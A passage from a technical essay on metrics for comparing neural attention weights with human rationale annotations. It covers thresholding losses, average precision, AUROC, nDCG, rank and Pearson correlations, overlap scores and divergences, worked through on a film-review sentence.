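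### How much correlation a cutoff removes

Splitting a graded variable into two categories is called dichotomisation, and its effect on correlations has an exact formula if the variables are jointly normal. *The Cost of Dichotomization* (Cohen, 1983) gives the formula for the case where only one of the two variables is split. Here, that variable could be the human map, with the model's attention left graded.

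Let $X$ be a standard normal variable and select all cases above a cutoff $z$. Let $p$ be the proportion selected and $\varphi(z)$ the height of the normal curve at the cutoff. The covariance between $X$ and the resulting mask is $\varphi(z)$, and the standard deviation of the mask is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The correlation between $X$ and its own mask is therefore

$$d = \frac{\varphi(z)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

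If $X$ and $Y$ are jointly normal with correlation $r$, then $Y$ is related to the mask only through $X$, and the correlation between $Y$ and the mask is $d \times r$.

| Share selected | Factor $d$ | A correlation of 0.60 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 25% | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| 10% | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| 5% | 0.47 | 0.28 |

The loss is smallest for a split at the median and grows as the selection becomes more extreme. Rationales usually cover well under half of a text, so the larger losses apply to them. For the two sets of film-review rationales, thresholding would multiply the correlation by 0.76 in the set that covers 31.4 per cent of the words and by 0.53 in the set that covers 7.2 per cent. An underlying correlation of 0.60 would therefore appear as 0.46 in the first set and 0.32 in the second.

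A weaker correlation is also harder to detect. Cohen calculates that with 80 cases and a true correlation of 0.30, splitting one variable at the mean reduces the chance of a significant result from 78 to 57 per cent. A study that kept the variable graded could have the same 57 per cent chance with 50 cases.

If both variables are split at the median, their correlation becomes

$$\frac{2\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

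so 0.60 falls to 0.41. Cohen had applied the factor of 0.80 twice, which gives 0.38. MacCallum and colleagues point out that this is a mistake. It is easy to see why when $r$ is 1. Two identical maps have identical masks, so the correlation must stay at 1, whereas applying the factor twice would reduce it to 0.64. The two calculations nearly agree for weak correlations.

Attention data fit these formulas only loosely. Attention weights are usually far from normally distributed, with a few large values and many small ones, and they must sum to 1. Annotator shares take only a few values, and most words in a text may have a share of 0. When most of a variable's values are already bunched together, replacing them with a single value loses less information than it would for a normally distributed variable.

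The film sentence shows how far off the normal formula can be. Here are the ordinary correlations between each model's attention and the annotators' marks:

| | Both graded | Human map cut by majority | Both cut (top 2 for the model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Model B | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Model C | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

The majority mask selects a quarter of the words, for which the normal formula gives a factor of 0.73. The actual factors are 0.94 for A and 0.84 for C, so both lose less than the formula implies. B's correlation goes up because its weights on "drags" and "superb" are almost equal, and the mask gives the two words equal weight. Cohen notes that some non-normal data behave this way, but considers them uncommon in the social sciences. They may be more common in attention data, which include both flat maps and maps with one or two peaks.

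Thresholding can also raise a correlation by chance. MacCallum and colleagues simulated samples of 50 cases from normal data with a true correlation of 0.30, and splitting one variable into two categories raised the sample correlation 24 per cent of the time. A sentence usually has fewer than 50 words, so a higher score with a mask is weak evidence that the mask represents human attention better.

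Researchers therefore can't use the formulas to determine how much to correct a published score. But the formulas do show that the share of words selected can change a correlation considerably, even with the same model and annotators.

### When a mask is reasonable

A single annotator's highlights are already binary, so converting them to a mask loses nothing. Information is lost when researchers combine several annotators' highlights into one binary mask or threshold the model's attention to match it.

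Another defence of the mask is that small differences may be mostly noise. In model B, a difference between 0.11 and 0.12 probably means nothing, and one annotator's vote moves a word's share by 0.2. A mask removes noise between words on the same side of the cutoff but amplifies it near the cutoff, where a difference of one vote or 0.01 in attention decides whether a word counts. Cohen similarly objects that splitting imprecise measurements adds a new source of error to the existing one.

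A binary mask would be easier to defend if words fell into two distinct groups, those that people treat as reasons and those they don't. According to MacCallum and colleagues, the existence of distinct groups is perhaps the most common argument for splitting variables in psychology, but researchers have to demonstrate that the groups exist before relying on them. Attention researchers could start by checking the share of annotators who marked each word. If nearly all the shares are close to 0 or 1, a majority mask discards little. This might be the case for hate speech with an obvious slur, but probably not for a film review with many mildly positive phrases.

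Top-k masks also have the advantage of depending only on the order of the weights, so the softmax temperature doesn't affect them, though it can change a comparison of graded values. However, rank correlation has the same advantage and doesn't require a cutoff.

Some tasks require a selection of words, even if it represents attention poorly. Highlighting words for a reader is one, and Kamp and colleagues note that a short selection is easier to take in. Faithfulness tests that delete words also require a selection, but researchers can use more than one cutoff. Heyen and colleagues deleted the top 10, 30 and 50 per cent of words and combined the results, and Brinner and Zarrieß averaged over 19 selections, from 5 to 95 per cent. A study that only measures how closely a model's attention agrees with graded human attention doesn't need a selection, because it doesn't involve highlighting or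 deleting words.

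## Does sweeping over all thresholds solve the problem?

Researchers can try every possible cutoff for a model's attention weights and summarise the results in one number. This removes an arbitrary choice on the model's side. But the usual measures still require a binary human mask, and they depend only on the order of the model's weights.

### Scoring a ranking

Start with a cutoff above the model's highest weight and lower it gradually. Words then enter the selection in order of their weights. For model C, the first is "superb", followed by "plot", "drags", "acting" and the four function words, which tie. Against the majority mask, which contains "drags" and "superb", precision and recall develop like this:

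| Words selected | Latest addition | In the human mask? | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | superb | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | plot | no | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | drags | yes | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 4 | acting | no | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 8 | The, but, the, is | no | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Average precision (AP) is the average of these precision values, weighted by how much recall rises at each step:

$$\text{AP} = \sum_k (R_k - R_{k-1})\,P_k$$

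Recall rises by 0.5 when "superb" enters and by another 0.5 when "drags" enters, so model C's AP is 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.83. When no scores are tied, AP is the mean of the precision values at the marked words. *Algorithmic Foundations of Empirical X-risk Minimization* (2022) gives AP in this form as an estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC).

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the share of pairs, each made of one marked and one unmarked word, in which the marked word gets the higher weight. Ties count as half. The majority mask has two marked and six unmarked words, which makes 12 pairs. Model C gives the marked word the higher weight in all of them except "drags" against "plot", so its AUROC is 11/12, or 0.92. The name comes from an equivalent calculation, which takes the area under a curve of recall against the share of unmarked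 words selected as the cutoff falls.

An AUROC below 0.5 means that unmarked words usually score higher than marked ones. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, report an AUROC of 0.356 for last-layer attention in a sentiment classifier. Training the attention to follow rationales raised the AUROC to 0.786, but the scores from other explanation methods hardly changed.

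Recall at k is the share of the marked words that are among the model's k highest-scoring words. For model C, it is 0.5 at k = 2 and 1 at k = 3. Researchers often report it beside AP and AUROC, but unlike them, it depends on a cutoff. If k equals the number of marked words, precision, recall and F1 are equal because both masks select the same number of words.

Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2021), in *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation*, used all three measures in a competition where systems rated machine translations and scored each word as a possible error. They calculated the measures for each sentence separately and averaged them, because scores from different sentences are not necessarily comparable. The same concern applies to attention weights, which shrink as texts get longer, so ranking words from several texts together would partly rank them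 by text length.

### When few words are marked

Suppose annotators mark 5 words of a 100-word review, and a model ranks ten unmarked words first and the five marked words next. Each marked word outscores 85 of the 95 unmarked words, so AUROC is 0.89. But AP is only 0.22, because the model's top ten words are all unmarked. AUROC is still high because it counts the many unmarked words that the model ranks below the marked ones.

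Fomicheva and colleagues warned that AUROC can be overly optimistic on imbalanced data, so they added AP. Their annotators marked between 9 and 21 per cent of the words, depending on the language. Systems sometimes ranked differently on the two measures. On translations from Estonian into English, one system based on attention weights had an AUROC of 0.82 and an AP of 0.74. Another, based on the similarity of words in the two languages, had a higher AUROC (0.84) but a lower AP (0.71).

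AP has a drawback of its own, which is that its chance level varies. Random scores have an expected AUROC of 0.5 on any text. In the competition, their AP was between 0.28 and 0.36. For a random order of $n$ words, $m$ of them marked, the expected AP is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[H_n + \frac{m-1}{n-1}\,(n - H_n)\right], \qquad H_n = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n$$

In a long text, the expected AP of a random ranking is close to the share of words marked, but in a short text it can be much higher. When two of the film sentence's eight words are marked, it is 0.43, although the share marked is only 0.25. An AP is therefore hard to interpret without a random baseline from the same texts.

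### ERASER and the toolkits that followed

For the *ERASER* benchmark, DeYoung and colleagues used IoU F1 and token F1 to evaluate models that select words, and AUPRC to evaluate models that give every word a score. This division makes sense because a selection contains no ranking to sweep over. If model C's top two words, "superb" and "plot", were set to 1 and the rest to 0, its AP against the majority mask would fall from 0.83 to 0.38. But the division also means that the benchmark's results for the two types of model can't be compared with each other.

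DeYoung and colleagues compared attention with two other scoring methods, gradients and LIME, and included random scores as a baseline:

| Dataset | Average tokens per text | AUPRC, attention | AUPRC, random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | 4,761 | 0.506 | 0.014 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 3,583 | 0.525 | 0.074 |
| Film reviews | 774 | 0.417 | 0.259 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 327 | 0.235 | 0.244 |
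| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 303 | 0.244 | 0.186 |
| CoS-E (commonsense questions) | 28 | 0.606 | 0.594 |
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 16 | 0.395 | 0.357 |

Attention had the highest AUPRC of the three methods on five of the seven datasets, and DeYoung and colleagues took this as a sign that attention agrees better with human rationales. The result is less impressive when compared with the random baseline, because attention's highest value, 0.606 on CoS-E, is barely above chance, and on FEVER it did slightly worse than random scores.

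The large gains on the first two datasets may be an artefact of how AUPRC was calculated. Some programs join the points of the precision-recall curve with straight lines, starting from a conventional point with a recall of 0 and a precision of 1. If a model gives every word the same score, the curve has only one other point, where every word is selected, recall is 1 and precision is the share of words marked. The area under the line between the two points is a little over one half, even though the scores are uninformative. For Evidence Inference, where just over 1 per cent of tokens are marked, judging by the result for random scores, the area would be about 0.506, which matches the reported value. For BoolQ, it would be about 0.54, close to the reported 0.525.

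The benchmark's faithfulness results fit this explanation. On Evidence Inference, deleting the words with the most attention affected the model's confidence about as little as deleting random words (comprehensiveness of −0.002 and −0.001). This doesn't prove that the attention was even. AP as defined above avoids the problem. In the film sentence, a completely even map has an AP of 0.25 against the majority mask, while the straight-line method gives the same map 0.63.

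Later toolkits kept ERASER's measures. In *EvalxNLP*, Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) offer IoU F1 and token F1 for selected words, and AUPRC for comparing scores with a binary human mask. In their demonstration on film reviews, SHAP, which estimates each word's contribution by removing words in different combinations, had an AUPRC of 0.290. The other seven methods scored between 0.245 and 0.256. They conclude that SHAP's explanations align closely with human intuition, but show no random baseline. In ERASER, random scores reached an AUPRC of 0.259 on film reviews, so the other seven methods may be no better than chance, and SHAP only slightly better. This comparison is rough because splitting the texts into tokens differently could change the chance level.

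### Is AP an upper bound on plausibility?

In *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) tested whether translation models rely on the same context words as people do when, for example, choosing the gender of a pronoun. They reported both F1 and AUPRC. To calculate F1, they selected words that scored more than one standard deviation above the average for the text.

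They argue that F1 can be considered a lower bound on plausibility, because it depends heavily on the selection rule, and that AUPRC can be seen as an upper bound, as if the rule were optimal. The claim about F1 is reasonable, since a poor rule can make a good ranking look bad and another rule might have given a higher F1.

The second half doesn't hold in general, because AP is not the F1 of the best possible selection. In model B, for example, the one-standard-deviation rule selects "drags" and "superb". If the human mask contains only "superb", the word that all five annotators marked, B's precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.67. Its AP is only 0.50, because "superb" comes second in its ranking. F1, the supposed lower bound, is therefore higher than AP, the supposed upper bound. The highest F1 at any cutoff would be a real upper bound.

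Sarti and colleagues nevertheless used F1 for their main results. They expected it to give a more realistic picture, since annotators also had to decide which words to select. This is a good argument if the model's scores will be turned into highlights, but a weaker one for a study of attention itself, which doesn't require the model to select words.

### Averaging F1 over selection sizes

F1 can also be averaged over many cutoffs. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, select the top 5 per cent of tokens, then the top 10 per cent, and so on up to 95 per cent, and average the 19 F1 scores. They report this average alongside AUPRC and the F1 score for a selection the same length as the human rationale.

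No single selection size decides the result, but the average includes many sizes that don't match how much people marked. If people marked a fifth of a long text, 15 of the 19 selections are too long. Even a model that ranks every marked word first would average only 0.58, while random scores would average about 0.26, which leaves a narrow range for real models. On INAS, a set of scientific abstracts, a model trained on human rationales scored 0.406 and random scores got 0.255. Measured by AUPRC, the figures were 0.557 and 0.220.

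The choice of summary can also change which of two methods ranks higher. On film reviews, Brinner and Zarrieß compared their own earlier method, MaRC, with Shapley value sampling, a close relative of SHAP. Shapley sampling scored higher on AUPRC (0.442 against 0.428), but MaRC scored higher on the averaged F1 (0.404 against 0.390). These differences are small, but papers often rank methods by similarly small differences.

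### The human mask still needs a cutoff

All these measures sweep over the model's scores and leave the human mask fixed. The AP of the three models therefore depends on how many annotators must mark a word before it counts:

| Human mask | Words in the mask | A | B | C | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | superb | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Majority | drags, superb | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
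| Union | plot, drags, acting, superb | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.62 |

Model B looks more human than C against the majority mask and less human against the other two. AUROC shows the same reversal. B scores 1.00 and C scores 0.92 against the majority mask, but B scores lower than C in the top row (0.86 versus 1.00) and the bottom row (0.94 versus 1.00).

B's AP against the union mask is 0.90 because "plot", "but" and "acting" are tied in B and enter the selection together. At that point four of the five selected words are marked, so precision is 0.8.

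Fomicheva and colleagues had graded human values but reduced them to a binary mask by majority vote. In one of their examples, all three annotators marked "withdrawal" as a translation error, two marked "Austria" and "in", and one marked "20" and "August". They suggest that the share of annotators who mark a word indicates how serious the error is, and they list losing this information as a limitation of their evaluation.

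A majority mask can also exclude whole texts, because AP and AUROC are undefined when the mask is empty. Dropping these texts removes some of the cases where annotators disagreed most.

Even with a sweep over all thresholds, a small change in attention can change the score a lot. Suppose model B's weights on its top two words were swapped, so that "superb" had 0.16 and "drags" had 0.15. This would move only 0.01 of the attention and leave it as evenly spread as before, but B's AP against the unanimous mask would rise from 0.50 to 1.00.

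### Average precision against a soft rationale

Some researchers report AUPRC against graded human values, as Muscato and colleagues do with soft rationales. But the standard definition, which they also give, measures how well a model ranks rationale tokens above non-rationale tokens, so every word must be one or the other. "Drags", with an annotator share of 0.6, is neither, so someone must decide how to count it before the formula can be applied.

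One option is to threshold the human values, which gives an ordinary AP against a binary mask. Readers can interpret that AP only if the threshold is reported.

Another is to count each word in proportion to its annotator share. *Evaluating Classification Systems Against Soft Labels with Fuzzy Precision and Recall* (2023) provides a basis for this. It defines the overlap between two graded labels as the smaller of their values. When the model's side is a selection of the top $k$ words, each with the value 1, the smaller value is always the annotator share $a_i$, and precision and recall become

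$$P_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in \text{top } k} a_i, \qquad R_k = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{top } k} a_i}{\sum_i a_i}$$

This precision is the average of the precision values that the five annotators' own masks would give. But when it is used in the AP formula, Model A scores only 0.84 even though it ranks the words exactly as the annotators do, because selecting "drags" lowers precision for the two annotators who did not mark it. The highest possible score varies from text to text, so scores tend to be lower on texts with more disagreement, even if the model is equally good.

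The remaining option is to sweep over the human values too. With five annotators, one can make a mask of the words with at least one mark, another of the words with at least two, and so on up to five. One then calculates AP for each mask and averages the results. In the film sentence, requiring one mark gives the union mask, requiring two or three gives the majority mask, and requiring four or five gives the unanimous mask. A perfect ranking then scores 1 again, if every mask contains at least one word.

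| Reading of "AP against a soft rationale" | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human threshold at 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Words weighted by annotator share | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Average over human cutoffs | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.93 |

The readings differ on whether B or C is more human. They also use different scales, so a reported value of 0.80 could be close to the best possible score or well below it. A paper that uses AP with soft rationales needs to give the formula.

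### Normalised discounted cumulative gain

Research on search engines has a standard measure for graded relevance, because a web page can be more or less useful for a query. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) adds up the relevance of the ranked items and gives less weight to those further down:

$$\text{DCG} = \sum_i \frac{a_i}{\log_2(\text{rank}_i + 1)}, \qquad \text{nDCG} = \frac{\text{DCG}}{\text{DCG of the best order}}$$

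The first word counts fully, the second counts 0.63 times its share, the third 0.5 and the fourth 0.43. Model C ranks "superb", "plot", "drags" and "acting" in that order, so its DCG is

$$1.0 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.63 + 0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.43 = 1.51$$

The best order gives 1.56, and C's nDCG is 0.97. Model A scores 1.00, and model B scores 0.90 when its tied words share the average weight of their positions. nDCG needs no human cutoff, and its penalty for a mistake depends on the mistake's size and position. B loses more for placing "drags" above "superb" at the top of the list than C does for placing "plot" above "drags" one place further down, although each pair differs by two votes.

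That difference in penalties comes from the discount, which reflects how people start at the top of search results and often stop early. There is no comparable reason for a disagreement about the two most important words in a sentence to matter more than one about the second and third.

The gain is also a choice. A common version replaces the relevance $a_i$ with $2^{g_i} - 1$, where $g_i$ is a whole-number grade. If each word's grade is its number of marks, "superb" has a gain of 31 and "drags" has a gain of 7. B's nDCG then falls from 0.90 to 0.75, while C's rises slightly to 0.98.

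nDCG scores are high even for poor rankings. A random order of the film sentence's words would score 0.63 on average, and the exact reverse of the annotators' order would score 0.42. As with AP, a random baseline is necessary.

nDCG uses only the order of the model's weights. If B's weights on "drags" and "superb" were swapped, its nDCG would be 0.99, higher than C's. But B would still spread its attention almost evenly over all eight words, while C gives half of its attention to "superb", which matches that word's normalised share from the annotators.

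## Which measures compare two graded maps directly?

Several measures compare a model's weights with graded human values without a cutoff on either side. Rank correlations use only how the words rank by value. Pearson correlation also uses the spacing between the values, but it does not depend on how concentrated a map is. Cosine similarity, histogram intersection and the divergences do, and the earth mover's distance also depends on the positions of the words in the text.

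In the film sentence, model C scores as more human than model B on all of these measures. Comparing the majority mask with each model's top two words gives the opposite ranking. The scores below compare each model's attention with the normalised annotator shares. The last column shows the scores for a map that gives every word the same weight, 0.125.

| Measure | Perfect score | A | B | C | Even map |
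|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 1 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.95 | undefined |
| Kendall's τ-b | 1 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.88 | undefined |
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 0.998 | 0.89 | 0.945 | undefined |
| Cosine similarity | 1 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| Mean absolute error | 0 | 0.025 | 0.123 | 0.038 | 0.138 |
| Histogram intersection | 1 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Graded IoU | 1 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
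| KL divergence, human to model (bits) | 0 | 0.16 | 1.09 | 0.17 | 1.31 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence (bits) | 0 | 0.053 | 0.314 | 0.048 | 0.366 |
| Earth mover's distance (words) | 0 | 0.28 | 1.17 | 0.23 | 1.25 |

B's flatness barely lowers its three correlations. Its Pearson correlation is 0.89, although its histogram intersection is 0.51, close to the even map's. The best-scoring model also depends on the measure, with A ahead in most rows and C slightly ahead in the last two.

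### Spearman and Kendall correlation

Spearman's correlation compares each word's rank in the two maps. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of word $i$ and there are $n$ words, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Kendall's τ considers pairs of words. With $N_c$ pairs in the same order in both maps and $N_d$ pairs in opposite orders, it is

$$\tau = \frac{N_c - N_d}{n(n-1)/2}$$

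Both range from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. *Signal and Noise* (2025) points out that, without ties, τ is twice the share of pairs in the same order, minus 1. A τ of 0.6 therefore means the maps agree on the order of 80 per cent of pairs.

Graded human maps nearly always contain ties, because every unmarked word has the value 0. Spearman correlation is usually calculated by giving tied words the average of their ranks and then taking the Pearson correlation between the ranks. The four function words in the film sentence occupy ranks 5 to 8, so each gets 6.5. Model A gives "but" slightly more weight than the other three, and this difference among unmarked words is the only reason A scores 0.96 instead of 1.

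Ties also limit Kendall's τ. A tied pair counts as neither agreement nor disagreement, but it stays in the denominator. *Swap distance minimization in SOV languages. Cognitive and mathematical foundations* (2023), a study of word order, shows that τ can't exceed 1/3 when five of six values tie. In the film sentence, 7 of the 28 pairs tie in the human map, so the limit is 0.75. A common variant, τ-b, adjusts the denominator:

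$$\tau_b = \frac{N_c - N_d}{\sqrt{(N_c+N_d+T_h)(N_c+N_d+T_m)}}$$

Here $T_h$ is the number of pairs that tie only in the human map and $T_m$ the number that tie only in the model's. Model A has 21 pairs in the same order, none in the opposite order and three that tie only in the human map, which gives 0.94.

The adjustment works fully only if both maps have the same ties, and attention weights rarely tie exactly. Suppose annotators marked 5 words of a 100-word review, each with a different share. A model that ranked those five words highest and in the right order, but gave slightly different weights to the other 95, would have a τ-b of 0.31 and a Spearman correlation of 0.38. The rank correlation on a long text can therefore be low almost entirely because of unmarked words. Reporting the highest value that ties in the human map allow would make such results easier to interpret.

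*Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) examines the problem in machine translation, where human quality scores often tie. In one example, the human scores for six translations are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One scoring method swaps the last two scores and gets the rest right, while another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Their τ-b values are almost the same (0.78 and 0.77), although the first method gets 1 of the 15 pairs wrong and the second gets 6 wrong. *Ties Matter* proposes measuring the share of all pairs that a method orders or ties correctly, which is 0.93 for the first method and 0.60 for the second.

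For the film sentence, the same count gives 0.89 for A, 0.79 for B and 0.93 for C. C overtakes A because it gives all four function words exactly 0.01, while A gives "but" 0.04 and the others 0.02. This difference is a poor reason to call C more human. Deutsch and colleagues recognise that their count unfairly penalises methods that rarely produce ties, so they also turn some nearly equal scores into ties, choosing how many by optimising the measured agreement. If weights within 0.02 of each other counted as tied, A would score 1. But this tolerance is also a cutoff, though a milder one than a binary mask needs.

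### Pearson correlation and cosine similarity

Let $h_i$ be the human value and $p_i$ the model's attention weight for word $i$, with means $\bar h$ and $\bar p$. The Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)(p_i-\bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2 \sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}}$$

Pearson's correlation ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the paired values from the two maps follow a straight line. Ties and zeros need no special treatment, but the correlation is undefined if either map is constant.

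Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, recommend the Pearson correlation over Kendall's τ for word scores. Their example compares two explanations of the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." The word "great" scores 1.00 in one and 0.80 in the other. The other six words score between 0.01 and 0.06 in both, but in opposite orders. Kendall's τ is −0.43, because 15 of the 21 word pairs are among those six words. The Pearson correlation is 0.99.

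Jukić and colleagues also compared Pearson and Kendall correlations on real explanations of two networks, using four datasets. The Pearson correlations were generally higher, for example 0.94 against 0.68 for one pair of explanation methods on long film reviews. They take this as a sign that Pearson estimates agreement better, but a measure isn't better just because it gives higher scores. Their "Rashomon" example is a stronger argument, though it overlooks that a single large value can dominate a Pearson correlation. Any two maps of that sentence with nearly all their weight on "great" would correlate almost perfectly, however the remaining weight was spread over the other words.

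Pearson correlation also does not measure how flat a map is, because it stays the same when all the weights are multiplied by a positive number or a constant is added to them. Model B is close to a mixture of one part human map and nine parts even map. Such a mixture has a Pearson correlation of 1 with the human map, but a histogram intersection of only about 0.5.

Cosine similarity leaves out the subtraction of the means:

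$$\cos(h,p) = \frac{\sum_i h_i p_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i h_i^2 \sum_i p_i^2}}$$

For maps without negative values, cosine similarity ranges from 0 for no shared words to 1 for proportional maps. It gives the same result for raw and normalised annotator shares, and unlike Pearson it lowers B's score noticeably, to 0.69. However, its baseline depends on the length of the text. In the film sentence, an even map has a cosine of 0.59 with the human map. If the same four words had the same shares in a 100-word text, the cosine would be 0.17.

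A measure can also combine ranks with Pearson correlation. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) ranks the regions of each picture, averages the ranks over many pictures and correlates the averages. Ranking the averages again, as Spearman's correlation would, discards their spacing and can exaggerate small changes between nearly tied regions. In the paper's tests, though, both versions showed similar trends.

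### Histogram intersection and mean absolute error

For two maps that each sum to 1, histogram intersection adds up the smaller value for every word:

$$\text{HI} = \sum_i \min(h_i, p_i) = 1 - \tfrac12\sum_i |h_i - p_i|$$

This measure is the share of attention that the two maps place on the same words. For model C, "plot" contributes 0.10, "drags" 0.20, "acting" 0.05 and "superb" 0.50, for a total of 0.85. The remaining 0.15 is attention that C places on the wrong words.

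Mean absolute error (MAE) divides the same differences by the number of words:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac1n\sum_i |h_i-p_i|$$

The two measures always rank models identically on a single text. Across texts, MAE is misleading because attention weights shrink as texts get longer. In a 100-word text with the same four marked words, an even map would have an MAE of 0.019. This looks better than model A's 0.025 in the film sentence, although the even map contains no information about which words matter.

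Both measures handle ties and zeros, but they treat a given loss of attention the same way whichever word loses it. If C's 0.05 on "acting" moved to "drags", its histogram intersection would stay at 0.85, even though "acting", which one annotator marked, would now get no attention.

Histogram intersection gives the same value when the two maps are swapped, yet it penalises missing words more than extra ones. Suppose people divide their attention equally among four of eight words. A model that divides its attention equally between only two of those four scores 0.50, while one that divides it equally among all four and two others scores 0.67. Pearson correlation is 0.58 in both cases. The intersection scores differ because each map must sum to 1, so the first model puts half of its attention on its two words beyond what people gave them, while the second puts only a third on the wrong words.

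### Graded IoU and Dice

IoU and F1 for binary masks have graded versions that replace counts of words with sums of values. (F1 is called the Dice score in image research.)

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_i \min(h_i,p_i)}{\sum_i \max(h_i,p_i)}, \qquad \text{Dice} = \frac{2\sum_i \min(h_i,p_i)}{\sum_i h_i + \sum_i p_i}$$

Both range from 0 to 1 and reach 1 only if the maps are equal. If we apply the same cutoff to both maps and move it gradually from 0 to 1, the intersections of the resulting masks add up to $\sum\min$ and the unions add up to $\sum\max$. Graded IoU divides the first total by the second, so it counts every cutoff instead of choosing one.

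When both maps sum to 1, graded Dice is identical to histogram intersection (HI), and graded IoU equals HI/(2 − HI). The raw annotator shares in the film sentence sum to 2.0. Without normalisation, an attention map that sums to 1 cannot have a graded IoU above 0.5 with those shares, even if it is exactly proportional to them.

Another way to extend these scores multiplies the two values instead of taking the smaller one. The product form of Dice is

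$$\frac{2\sum_i h_i p_i}{\sum_i h_i + \sum_i p_i}$$

Developers often use the product form of Dice to train networks that outline objects in pictures. It agrees with ordinary Dice on binary masks, but Wang, Ning and Blaschko (2023) show in *Jaccard Metric Losses* that the corresponding form of IoU fails when the human labels are graded. For a single pixel with a human value $y$ above 0 and a model value $x$, this form of IoU is $xy/(x+y-xy)$, which rises until $x$ reaches 1, whatever $y$ is. They propose replacements, one of which is equivalent to $\sum\min/\sum\max$, and prove that these reach their best value only when the two maps are equal.

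Product-form Dice has the same fault. For one word with a human value of 0.6, the scores are:

| Model value | Product-form Dice | Dice with min | IoU with min and max |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The problem persists when the maps sum to 1. An exact copy of the annotators' map of the film sentence has a product-form Dice of 0.36, while a model with all its attention on "superb" scores 0.50. C also scores higher than A (0.34 against 0.31).

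Wang, Popordanoska and colleagues (2023), in *Dice Semimetric Losses*, applied the min version of Dice to medical scans that several experts had outlined. They trained networks on either a majority mask or the average of the experts' outlines. In one brain-tumour task, where the experts disagreed most, the network trained on the majority mask had a Dice score of 58.6 per cent against that mask, compared with 52.4 per cent for the network trained on the average. They also applied nine cutoffs, from 0.1 to 0.9, to both the network's output and the experts' average, and averaged the nine Dice scores. On this measure, the network trained on the average scored 55.1 per cent and the one trained on the majority mask 38.7 per cent. Averaging over cutoffs suits outputs and labels that share a scale, but not raw annotator shares and attention weights, since a share of 0.6 and a weight of 0.3 can represent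 the same emphasis.

### Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the human map to the model's is

$$\text{KL}(h\,\|\,p) = \sum_i h_i \log_2\frac{h_i}{p_i}$$

KL divergence has no upper limit. Because it depends on ratios, it is particularly sensitive to words that people marked but the model gives almost no attention. Words with a human value of 0 add nothing themselves, and model attention on them matters only because it leaves less for the other words. For model B, "superb" alone contributes 0.87 of the total 1.09 bits, because B gives it 0.15 and people give it 0.5.

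In the opposite direction, from model to human, the divergence is infinite for all three models because each puts some weight on words that no annotator marked.

Even in the usable direction, a zero in the model's map makes the result infinite. A softmax never produces an exact zero, but rounding, thresholding and sparse attention mechanisms do, so researchers add a small constant to the weights. If C moved all its weight from "acting" to "drags", its divergence would be 4.84 bits with a constant of about $2\times10^{-16}$, and 0.63 bits with 0.001. An even map scores 1.31 bits, so C would look far worse than an even map with the first constant and much better with the second. A KL score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which constant was used.

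Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the problem by comparing both maps with their average, $m = (h+p)/2$:

$$\text{JS} = \tfrac12\text{KL}(h\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m)$$

Jensen-Shannon divergence treats the two maps symmetrically, accepts zeros, and lies between 0 and 1 with base-2 logarithms. A word that people gave no attention adds half of the model's attention on that word to the divergence. Model A puts 0.10 of its attention on the four function words, which account for 0.050 of its total divergence of 0.053. Model C puts only 0.04 there, so its divergence is slightly lower even though it overrates "plot". This small difference depends on zeros from only five annotators.

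Some software reports the square root of the divergence, which would turn A's 0.053 into 0.23, so researchers need to state which version they used.

### Earth mover's distance

All the measures so far ignore position. If a model attends to the word next to the one people marked, it gets no more credit than if it attended to a word at the other end of the text. Earth mover's distance (EMD) treats attention as a pile of earth and calculates the least work needed to turn one map into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance. For words in a line, this is the sum of the absolute differences between the running totals:

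$$\text{EMD} = \sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left|\sum_{i=1}^{k}(h_i - p_i)\right|$$

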